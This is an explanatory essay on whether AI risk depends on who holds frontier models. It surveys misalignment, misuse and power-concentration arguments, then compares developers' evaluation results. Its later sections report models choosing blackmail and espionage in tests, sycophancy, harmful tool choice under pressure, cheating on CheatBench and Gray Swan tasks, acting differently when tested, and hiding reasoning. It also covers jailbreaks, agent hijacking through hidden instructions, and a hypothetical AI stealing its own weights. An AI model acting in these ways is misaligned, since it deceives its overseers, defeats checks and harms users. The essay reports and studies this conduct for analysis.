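# Does AI safety depend on who holds the most powerful systems?

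## What does the objection say?

Much of AI safety policy concerns who gets to have the most capable AI systems. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. AI companies spend money to protect their models from theft. Politicians and executives say their country or firm has to reach some level of AI first, because otherwise somebody worse will. They have economic and military reasons for saying so, but they regularly cite safety too.

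One objection is that controlling who holds the most powerful AI systems doesn't make anybody much safer. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, it will be about as dangerous in Washington as in Beijing, and in a company's data center as in a thief's. Who holds it may still determine who is rich and who is strong.

Two terms make the argument easier to state. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Its *holder* is whoever can run it and decide on its use, however they came by it. The objection then goes:

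1. An advanced AI system will be about as safe, or as unsafe, with one holder as with another.
2. Policy aimed at who the holder is (racing to build first, export controls on chips, guarding models against theft) helps safety only if some holders are safer than others.
3. So such policy buys power, and not safety.

The first premise only compares holders, so it would be true whether they were all perfectly safe or all headed for catastrophe. But the people who make the argument tend to be worried. Scott Alexander writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that nobody currently knows how to align AI (roughly, to make it want what people want it to want), so even the big companies don't have the situation under control, and there is no such control for hobbyists with free models to spoil.

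Someone who accepts the objection can still favor export controls, but only as *realpolitik*, politics based on power and interest rather than ideals. A government may have excellent reasons to want its rivals behind it, and on this view it should give those reasons and stop calling them safety. Most people who make the argument don't use the term "realpolitik".

### What it takes to hold a model

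A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, plus a fairly short program that applies them to whatever the user types. To train the model, the developer starts with random numbers, shows the model some text, compares its guess at the next word with the real next word, and adjusts the numbers so that the guess would have been a little better. The developer repeats this over trillions of words on thousands of specialized chips. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for outputs that score well. Models learn to carry out long tasks and refuse some requests this way.

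Training an AI model produces a file that costs a fortune in chips and electricity to make but almost nothing to copy. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model, which is why people worry so much about theft.

*Safeguards* are everything that limits harm from a model. Trained refusals are in the weights, but filters, monitoring, access rules and the ability to shut the model off are in the systems the developer runs around it. A thief who copies the weights doesn't get those systems.

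There are six ways to get hold of a model:

- Build it. This takes chips, power, data and people who know the algorithms, and few organizations have enough of all four to do it at the frontier.
- Steal it. A thief can copy the weights and run the finished model, or take the algorithms and train a new one.
- Distil it. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities. The copier never touches the original weights.
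- Download it. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, and anyone may run and alter them.
- Rent it. A customer sends requests to the developer's computers and gets answers back. The developer keeps the weights and can cut the customer off, so a renter is a holder only in a thin sense.
- Take charge of it. A government can take over a company's models by law, by contract or by force, and nobody has to copy anything.

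Having a model also doesn't give someone the ability to make the next one. Alexander was among the people who objected to OpenAI's early plan to publish its work. He says they assumed AI would take the form of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with a copy would then be a frontier lab. Progress turned out to take huge amounts of computing. Alexander writes that people who download a model today can use it but not improve on it. That goes a bit far, since they can retrain it for new purposes, but they can't easily advance the frontier from a laptop.

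### Three harms

People in this debate use "safe" in at least three senses, and the objection is much stronger against one of them than against the other two.

*Misalignment* means that a model pursues ends that neither its developer nor its user wants. At the extreme, it leads to *loss of control*, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. The fear is greatest for *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The objection is also strongest there, because the holder's intentions would no longer matter once control was lost. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped human control might take that place itself and subordinate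 the state that built it along with everyone else.

The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar argument in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). In an arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark calls the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks) a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, because he thinks we are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

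Who holds a system could still affect the risk of misalignment. A careful developer might catch a fault that a careless one would miss, or might wait when the other wouldn't. The objection holds only if such differences are small, which may not be true of real developers.

*Misuse* means that a person uses a working model to do harm, for example in a cyberattack. The objection is weak here because the model does what its users ask, so the risk depends almost entirely on who they are and what is there to stop them. A company that watches for hacking and closes accounts poses less risk than a criminal gang running the same weights on its own machines. Alexander is relaxed about the takeover risk from open-weight models but finds human misuse "more troubling", because anybody can download a model trained not to hack and retrain it to hack. He still doesn't want to fight for a ban in advance,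 since he expects the first AI-assisted attacks to be limited in scale and governments to react quickly. His argument is about when to act, and he still assumes that some holders are worse than others.

*Domination* means that the holder uses the model to rule over other people. The objection has a problem with this harm because its conclusion contrasts power with safety. If the danger is that somebody will use AI to seize lasting power, the safety question is who gets that power.

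The first premise could still hold if almost anyone would abuse power on that scale. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that the best way to keep bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* he abandons that view, because he now expects things to be chaotic enough that even good people will be tempted. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside America. But even if everyone would be tempted to abuse such power, not everyone would be equally likely to do it. A holder who answers to courts, voters and a free press faces more obstacles than one who doesn't, unless the AI is capable enough to overcome them all.

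The harms also interact. Suppose the future goes well only if people keep control of the first superintelligence and a decent holder has it. With invented numbers, if the chance of losing control is 30% and the chance that the decent side wins is 50%, the chance of a good outcome is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. If the decent side races, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but the hurry raises the chance of losing control to 50%, so the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.7, still 35%. If the hurry raised the risk of losing control to only 40%, racing would improve the chance of a good outcome to 42% (0.6 × 0.7). So a person who cares a great deal about who wins could favor or oppose racing, depending on how much danger they think it adds.

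### The belief that the winner decides

The opposite belief, that whoever builds powerful AI first decides how things turn out, predates OpenAI and is part of the reason it exists. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released through the two men's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

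A month later Altman proposed that the group create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", since a future with widely distributed AI seemed the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. By November he was also planning bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, as he told Musk in an email that OpenAI later published.

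Most of this is about domination. In February 2016 Musk wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind, Google's AI lab, won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, addressed misalignment more clearly that January, in a message answering a critic of OpenAI's openness. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind, so it would make sense to share less as AI got closer. This is a reason to care who holds the system even when the fear is misalignment, and it depends on some builders being willing to take more trouble than others to make AI safe.

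Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for winning in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* starts with military power. He writes that in the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a *lead* (the time a rival needs to match the most advanced developer) of one to three years might be just as decisive. If AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply (an intelligence explosion), a lead of only months might be enough.

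He then argues about all three harms, though he doesn't separate them this way. A dictator with superintelligence could police a population with obedient robots, remove the risk of coups and stay in power more or less forever. North Korea could put millions of AI scientists to work on biological weapons. And a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it for safety, say by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin.

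The argument about pausing requires somebody to be far enough ahead to slow down, and then to do it. It doesn't require Americans to be better at alignment than anyone else. Aschenbrenner also suspects that China would be less cautious, but his argument depends mostly on the lead, which he thought the United States was already losing. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quoted his forecast that key AGI breakthroughs would reach the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Rendall and colleagues doubt the plan because it assumes that China would not start a preventive war while the United States pulled ahead, and that Washington would treat a safety regime as an important goal once it had won.

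The idea of an AI race became official policy in Washington, with much less attention to slowing down. In July 2025, the Trump administration published a plan called "Winning the Race". According to Ford (2025) in Lawfare, the plan treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security and calls for removing red tape that holds back innovation. The administration's web page for the *AI Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards.

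In September 2026, President Trump said that winning the AI race would help address the risks of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The objection contradicts this claim. He also played down the need for checks and worried aloud about losing America's edge over China. Later that month he told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins AI, whoever wins SI, whoever wins super intelligent wins", as quoted in Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'*. "SI" is his administration's new name for AI in general and has little to do with superintelligence in the strict sense. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* adds that leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China signed.

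The US government has been less single-minded in practice than the speeches suggest. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

### The reply

The usual reply to the objection grants the first premise and disputes the second. Even if every holder is equally dangerous, it matters how many there are, since each one is another chance for the same disaster, and how soon they get the systems. Theft can also undo other people's caution. *Summary of Situational Awareness* reports Aschenbrenner's view that safety efforts in the United States will be mostly irrelevant if others steal the weights of an AGI. However, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* raises the possibility, without calling it likely, that a developer whose model nobody can steal keeps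 its lead for longer and so has more reason to race for it. Protecting models from theft may still be worth doing, even if no holder is any safer than another.

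## Why might a dangerous AI system be equally dangerous in anyone's hands?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, have made the fullest case that a dangerous AI system would be equally dangerous in anyone's hands, at least for superintelligence. They argue this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025), they write that if any company or group on the planet builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everybody on Earth will die. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case, it makes no difference whether the builder is a company or an army, a liberal democracy or a dictatorship.

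Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could build a safe superintelligence with present methods and understanding, however good their intentions. They aren't talking about today's chatbots, and they don't think safe superintelligence will always be impossible.

### Why the builder's wishes drop out

Their argument starts with how developers make a model. Training sets a model's weights automatically, so engineers don't write them and can't read them the way programmers read code. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a critical review of the book, reports that it compares developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will turn into behavior. Some researchers try to work out what goes on inside models, a field called interpretability. They have made progress, but Neel Nanda, who leads such work at Google DeepMind, said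 in 2024 that it was ridiculous to conclude from this that they had the problem under control.

Training also shapes a model's behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior. A model that is honest because it values honesty gets the same reward as one that is honest because honesty scores well. The two may behave differently later, when honesty is no longer rewarded. MIRI often compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having surviving offspring and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food.

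Developers have to decide which goal a superintelligence should have (*outer alignment*) and get that goal, or any goal they choose, into the system (*inner alignment*). MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, and it is also the reason a system might be equally dangerous in anyone's hands. If developers could install goals reliably, it would matter a great deal who chose them, because a tyrant would install a tyrant's goals. But if nobody can, a tyrant would have no more control over the system's goals than anyone else.

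A system with the wrong goals might be harmless if it didn't pursue them very hard, but people want AI that can finish long and difficult jobs, which requires it to keep working when things get in its way. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which takes pieces and closes off moves because that is how to win, not because it hates its opponent. Having more resources helps with almost any goal, and being switched off or retrained gets in the way. A superintelligence could therefore come into conflict with people without any malice. Stephen Hawking, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compared us to ants whose anthill lies where somebody wants to build a hydroelectric dam.

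Even a careful developer cannot safely test how a model behaves when it is able to take over, which is the situation that matters most. If a weaker model misbehaves, its developer can fix it and try again, but a model strong enough to take over might behave well only until it had a real chance. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can already often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes act differently when they notice. In MIRI's view, training a model against suspicious reasoning could make matters worse, since the model might only learn to hide such reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humanity gets one real try, and add that any scheme for getting a second would itself have to work the first time.

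On this account, the careful developer may have a better test record than the careless one, and a system that is just as deadly.

The builder of a misaligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) would gain nothing from it, because they couldn't direct it at others as they could an ordinary weapon. MIRI says that if you build one, "the ASI has you," and compares it to a suicide bomb that kills its developer along with the rest of the world.

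None of this applies to weaker systems that follow instructions, and MIRI's own researchers don't think it does. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated several possible futures for each kind of risk. They rated the risk of loss of control as high for both a US government project racing for dominance and a world where private companies carry on with little regulation. They rated the risk of misuse as low for the government project but high for the private companies. These ratings are only judgments, but they come from people who accept premise one for loss of control and plainly reject it for misuse.

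### The same methods, the same pressure

The case so far depends on what no developer can do. A more ordinary reason to expect similar results from different developers is that they do similar things.

In March 2023, the AI company Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Four months later, as MIRI recounts, its rival OpenAI admitted that current techniques would not be enough for superintelligence. One of the main techniques was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. OpenAI said this would fail because people can't reliably judge the work of systems much smarter than they are. That limit applies to raters in any country or company.

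OpenAI set up a team to solve the problem and disbanded it ten months later, after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said the company was cutting corners on safety. This could show that OpenAI was unusually careless, or it could show how commercial pressure affects a developer that started with good intentions, but only the second reading supports premise one.

Rendall and colleagues explain how a race would add to that pressure. AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, so a race leaves less time for alignment work, draws money and people away from it, and makes rivals keep secrets they might otherwise have shared. It could also push developers to loosen restraints on their systems. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than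 fall behind. If several powers each did this, the risks would add up.

That is why they call loss of control a third danger of an arms race, after the familiar dangers of falling behind and starting a war. Two of the three had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people who think racing is in their interest underestimate the risks and overestimate what the winner would gain.

But the argument about racing conflicts in one way with Yudkowsky and Soares's. A race can only make AI more dangerous by squeezing out safety work if that work does some good. Rendall and colleagues think it might. They call it uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would clash with ours, and they want countries to share whatever solutions they find, because no state gains if its rival loses control. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about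 permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and colleagues fear a world in which many groups are trying to build superintelligence and the least cautious one decides what happens. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. On this view, some builders are more dangerous than others, but having a careful one in the lead may not help much.

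Tegmark makes a similar argument against the "entente" strategy that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described in 2024. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and hold back its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that sided with it. Eventually, its rivals would find it better to give up and take the deal. Tegmark replies in *The Hopium Wars* that if the West does this, China will too, and both will cut corners. Someone who far prefers democracies to dictatorships could fully accept that reply, because the coalition's better values would be no use if it couldn't control its own system.

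Tegmark is also unimpressed by what companies call alignment. He says most of the work trains models not to *say* bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to mention his beliefs. He challenged anybody to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and said any company that claimed to have a secret one was lying. He argued that nobody would hide a working plan, because a company that loses the race is far better off if the winner keeps control of its AGI than if the machines take over.

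Tegmark's argument is clever but goes too far. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that alignment techniques are often economically valuable because they make models more useful to customers. A company might keep a good technique secret, as it would any other trade secret, especially if it expected to win. But Tegmark is right that a method of keeping control is an unusual kind of secret, since its owner would want a competitor that won to have it.

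His own proposal would hold every builder to the same standard. Companies could develop AI that people can control as fast as they like, but before building anything more powerful they would have to show in numbers that it was safe, much as makers of jet engines have to show a failure rate. No AI developer can give such a figure for a superintelligence, while the current one for jet engines, he notes, is below 0.0001% per hour.

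### Amodei's answer

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published two years after the entente proposal, most directly denies premise one. Amodei recalls that when he was deciding whether to work on AI, some people imagined that building it was like rolling dice, with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thought that was fundamentally wrong. He writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make the risks very small.

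Like Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the outcome is a matter of chance. They also think everything depends on what people choose, but they mean the choice of whether to build superintelligence, while Amodei means the choice of how to build it. The danger could also be the same for every developer without being fixed or random. Suppose it falls every year as the whole field learns more, but at any given time is equal for everyone. Then it still makes no difference who the developer is. To refute the premise that the developer makes no difference, Amodei has to show that developers can make different choices in the same year and end up with different risks.

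The argument is easiest to make for misuse. He says that whether somebody can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them, and hardly anyone would disagree.

For loss of control, he lists three things that a developer can do better or worse. The first is to train the model carefully. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this would be enough, since they consider it vanishingly unlikely that a mature AI's preferences would match ours "no matter how it was trained". But they rely heavily on a comparison with evolution, and Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, check how it was going, try test cases and make changes. AI developers can do all of that, and some could do it more than others. They might still fail, but evolution's failure to instill its "goal" in us is weak evidence that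 they would.

Amodei also wants developers to look inside a model to see what it's really doing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that seeing a problem doesn't mean being able to fix it. That's true, but a developer who sees a problem and can't fix it can still avoid the harm by not going ahead with the model.

Amodei's best reason is that developers differ in whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. This would matter even if alignment were impossible, because a developer who refuses to run a dangerous system is safer than one who runs it. The book contains an example, though the story serves a different purpose there. An imagined AI named Sable steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus goes through the obstacles Sable gets past and finds that more cautious people could have made many of them harder. Sable's developers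 do no real safety testing, though it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. They also ignore that it has begun to think in a language they can't read.

MIRI answers that cautious projects may well halt, but incautious ones will carry on. This is a good answer to the question of whether the world survives, but it fails as a defense of premise one, because MIRI concedes that some projects are cautious and that their caution changes what they do.

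A more awkward problem for Amodei is that his company, which is supposed to hold back, has by its own account a strong reason to keep going. He says it would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he also says that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He does now want AI companies to slow down, and he lists requirements as well as willingness, presumably because willingness alone may not last.

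Amodei also argues that a careful developer can help everyone else. Its safe AI systems could help defend against careless or malicious ones. This would be valuable if someone had a system that was both powerful and trustworthy, but whether anyone can build one is the question in dispute. A careful company can also start what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its published safety methods and practices. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in it. This is plausible, but a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The account also comes from Anthropic's chief executive, whose company has no safety case for existing if he's wrong.

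If the race to the top works, it also makes premise one more true over time. Careless developers become more like the careful one, so it matters less who is ahead.

### It depends how hard alignment is

Much of this disagreement is about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which is unknown. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the possibilities into three groups. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques were largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe was a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, safety was essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI. The company didn't claim to know which was right.

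Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each build a superintelligence. The invented figures below give the chance that people lose control of each system.

| How hard alignment is | Careful developer | Careless developer | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very easy | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| Hard but possible | 15% | 45% | 30 points |
| Nearly impossible | 95% | 97% | 2 points |

A careless developer will still end up with a safe system if alignment is very easy, and a careful developer's efforts will be mostly wasted if it is nearly impossible. Care makes an enormous difference to the result only when the difficulty is between these extremes.

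Since nobody knows which row is correct, a sensible person has to average over them. Someone who gave each row a one-third chance would put the overall risk at 37% with the careful developer and about 48% with the careless one. Nearly all of that 11-point difference comes from the middle row. Someone who was 90% sure of the bottom row, and split the rest evenly between the other two, would get about 86% and 90%. Only a person with views this extreme could reasonably say that the choice of developer hardly matters.

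Even 2 points matter a lot when everyone's life is at stake, since 2% of eight billion people is 160 million. But if the bottom row is right, not building the system at all would remove the other 95 points too. That is why Yudkowsky and Soares focus on a worldwide ban rather than on picking the best developer. The ban they want is strict enough that nobody could keep more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

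The top row supports the objection less than it appears to. If alignment is easy, a superintelligence does what its holder wants, and the wrong holder can use it to rule over everybody else. Anthropic lists deliberate misuse and shifts in international power among the main dangers in its optimistic scenarios. So the two developers may be equally likely to keep control, but which of them does may matter more than ever. The holder is irrelevant to all three harms only if alignment is close to impossible.

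The figures in the middle row could also change. Competition might make the careful developer rush, raising its risk from 15% to 40%, or the careless developer might adopt the careful one's methods, lowering its risk from 45% to 20%. Either change would make the two developers almost equally dangerous, so premise one would be roughly true, but the second would be better because it lowers the risk.

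Which row we're in depends a lot on whether AI becomes dangerous gradually or all at once. Kraus thinks developers might use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system that could kill everyone is in a different situation from all earlier systems, so trusting the old methods would be like sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus replies that they never make clear why the change should be so abrupt. If it's gradual, a patient developer could learn from each step, which makes the middle row more likely, but patience may not help if the change is sudden.

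Experts have not settled this. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Mowshowitz agrees with the book's thesis, except that he would insert "probably" before "dies". Leike, while still at OpenAI, put the chance of extinction-level catastrophe between 10% and 90%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses no existential risk. On this evidence, it would be rash to be 90% sure of the bottom row. As a claim about loss of control, premise one needs close to that much confidence, either in the bottom row or in alignment being easy.

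Some developers get today's models to behave well more reliably than others do, but that doesn't settle whether their more powerful systems would be safer. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look just like the optimistic ones until somebody builds very powerful AI. A careful developer could do everything Amodei recommends, see only good results for years, and still have almost no better chance than a careless one of making very powerful AI safe.

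## How much do today's developers differ in safety?

Tests of today's models can at least show whether it matters now who trained them. If models from careful and careless companies behaved alike, premise one would look much stronger.

Today's developers don't behave alike, but two models from the same company often differ as much as models from rival companies. The companies with the best reputations for safety have also had some of the most alarming accidents.

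### Cheating, blackmail and other misalignment

Anthropic published one of the earlier comparisons, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. It tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated situations where they could reach their goals only by doing something harmful. In one, a model could use blackmail to prevent an imminent event. Passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) report that models which normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage. Anthropic found this behavior across developers, as premise one would predict, though it knew of no such case in real use. Scenarios designed this way are better for testing whether a behavior can occur than for ranking developers.

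That same summer, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. A Claude-based agent played users and invented unusual situations, and another copy of Claude scored the conversations. OpenAI's o3 often matched or beat Anthropic's best public models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were worse in several ways, especially in how readily they helped users do harm. Every model except o3 had some trouble with *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear, and in extreme cases this meant encouraging users who seemed delusional.

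Anthropic had no motive to flatter a competitor, so its praise for o3 is believable. But the scores are rough. Bowman and colleagues call their starting prompts fairly arbitrary and didn't aim to compare the companies precisely. The results were also soon out of date. By the time OpenAI (2025) published its half of the results in August, it had already released GPT-5, which it said was much less sycophantic.

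Some models behave safely only when they are not under pressure. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, a set of 5,874 tasks in which an agent can choose a safe method that keeps failing or a harmful one that works. On average, models chose the harmful method 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% of the time under pressure. o3 had the lowest rate without pressure, 2.2%, but it rose to 10.5% under maximum pressure. It reached 40.3% when the researchers also gave the harmful tool an innocent name, even though they had told the model what the tool did. Testing o3 only without pressure would therefore have made it seem much safer than it was. The models still differed a lot under pressure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%, slightly worse than Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller Chinese model.

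The most informative comparison so far is probably *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in September 2026. It gave nine AI agents the same assignments in ten categories. Each assignment makes clear that the agent should do its own work, and most also plant a clue that leads to a way of cheating. In one, the agent has to design a protein so that a manager can assess its ability, and a leftover log shows where a colleague's designs are. Reading the log is fine, but opening the colleague's file counts as cheating. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected, wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's work, and opened the file with its next command.

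The table gives each agent's overall rate, averaged over the ten categories, and its rates for two of those categories. The agent cheats in the mathematics tasks by opening a planted proof, and in the software tasks by looking for the existing fix to a bug it is supposed to repair itself.

| Agent | Developer | Overall | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 11% | 62% | 0% |
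| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 39% | 82% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 46% | 92% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 47% | 90% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 70% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 72% | 95% | 0% |
| DeepSeek's model | DeepSeek (China) | 75% | 52% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 75% | 98% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 78% | 98% | 15% |

The overall range of 11% to 78% suggests that developers get different results, but the company's name is a poor guide to where a model falls in that range. Anthropic's two models are 35 points apart and OpenAI's are 25 points apart, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are nearly tied. The Chinese models are near the bottom, along with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Even the best-scoring model cheated in most of the mathematics tasks.

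Small changes to a test can also change its results a lot. In a chess task, Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask the agent to show its ability against other players instead of to beat the best chess programs, and cheating fell sharply. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions often reduced cheating too, but didn't reliably prevent it. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score means only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned.

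Companies' claims about alignment deserve some suspicion because these measurements are so delicate. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the "most aligned" model available, but it did far worse than Claude Opus 5.5 on CheatBench. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's safety report, asks what OpenAI meant by "most aligned" and how it knew.

A second test found the same large differences. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated about 15 times as often as Opus 5.5. Among these three models, those that did well on one test tended to do well on the other. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had the lowest rate, 0.8%.

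It is less clear how well cheating at homework predicts loss of control. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's argument that a model can learn in training to pass a check without doing the work being checked, and that this habit can be a major cause of misalignment. That is a sensible reason to care about the scores, but none of these tests gives an agent a real chance to escape human control, the situation that worries MIRI most.

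### Helping people do harm

Differences between developers' safeguards against misuse are easier to interpret because the tests resemble actual misuse. A tester asks for help with a weapon or a cyberattack and records whether the model provides it.

The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI included a test of whether models would help with harmful requests, with some of the companies' external filters relaxed. When their instructions encouraged them to comply, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed advice on planning terrorist attacks, making drugs and bombs, and writing spyware, often after a simple direct request. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious than all three. Trained refusals therefore varied widely even between models from the same company. In practice, the filters that Anthropic didn't test might have stopped some of the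 requests.

The US government has mostly compared American models with Chinese ones, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When CAISI used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

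CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

These gaps are enormous, but CAISI has a stake in the outcome. Its work was part of a government plan to win the AI race, and the Commerce Secretary announced the results by declaring that "American AI dominates".

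The Chinese company Z.ai did better with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. The model held out longer than other Chinese open-weight models against attacks tailored to each model, but not as long as the American models. It also refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. But it never refused ten long tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

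A serious objection to such comparisons is that the models were not tested under the same conditions. CAISI tested the safeguards of the American models as the public gets them, including the companies' filters, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers with no filters added. Z.ai's own service might have done better, and CAISI acknowledges that results there could differ.

The objection matters much less for judging how dangerous GLM-5.2 is than for judging how carefully Z.ai trained it, because anybody can download the model and run it exactly as CAISI did, or remove its trained refusals as well. Z.ai chose to publish the weights, and that choice is a large part of the difference in safety.

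Filters probably don't explain most of the DeepSeek result, either. One of the four American models was gpt-oss, which OpenAI published with open weights. If the 8% is a simple average over all four models, gpt-oss can't have answered more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused every one, and that is still far below DeepSeek's 94%. CAISI also found real differences between developers when it compared GLM-5.2 with other Chinese open-weight models. It ran them all without added filters, so filters can't explain those differences.

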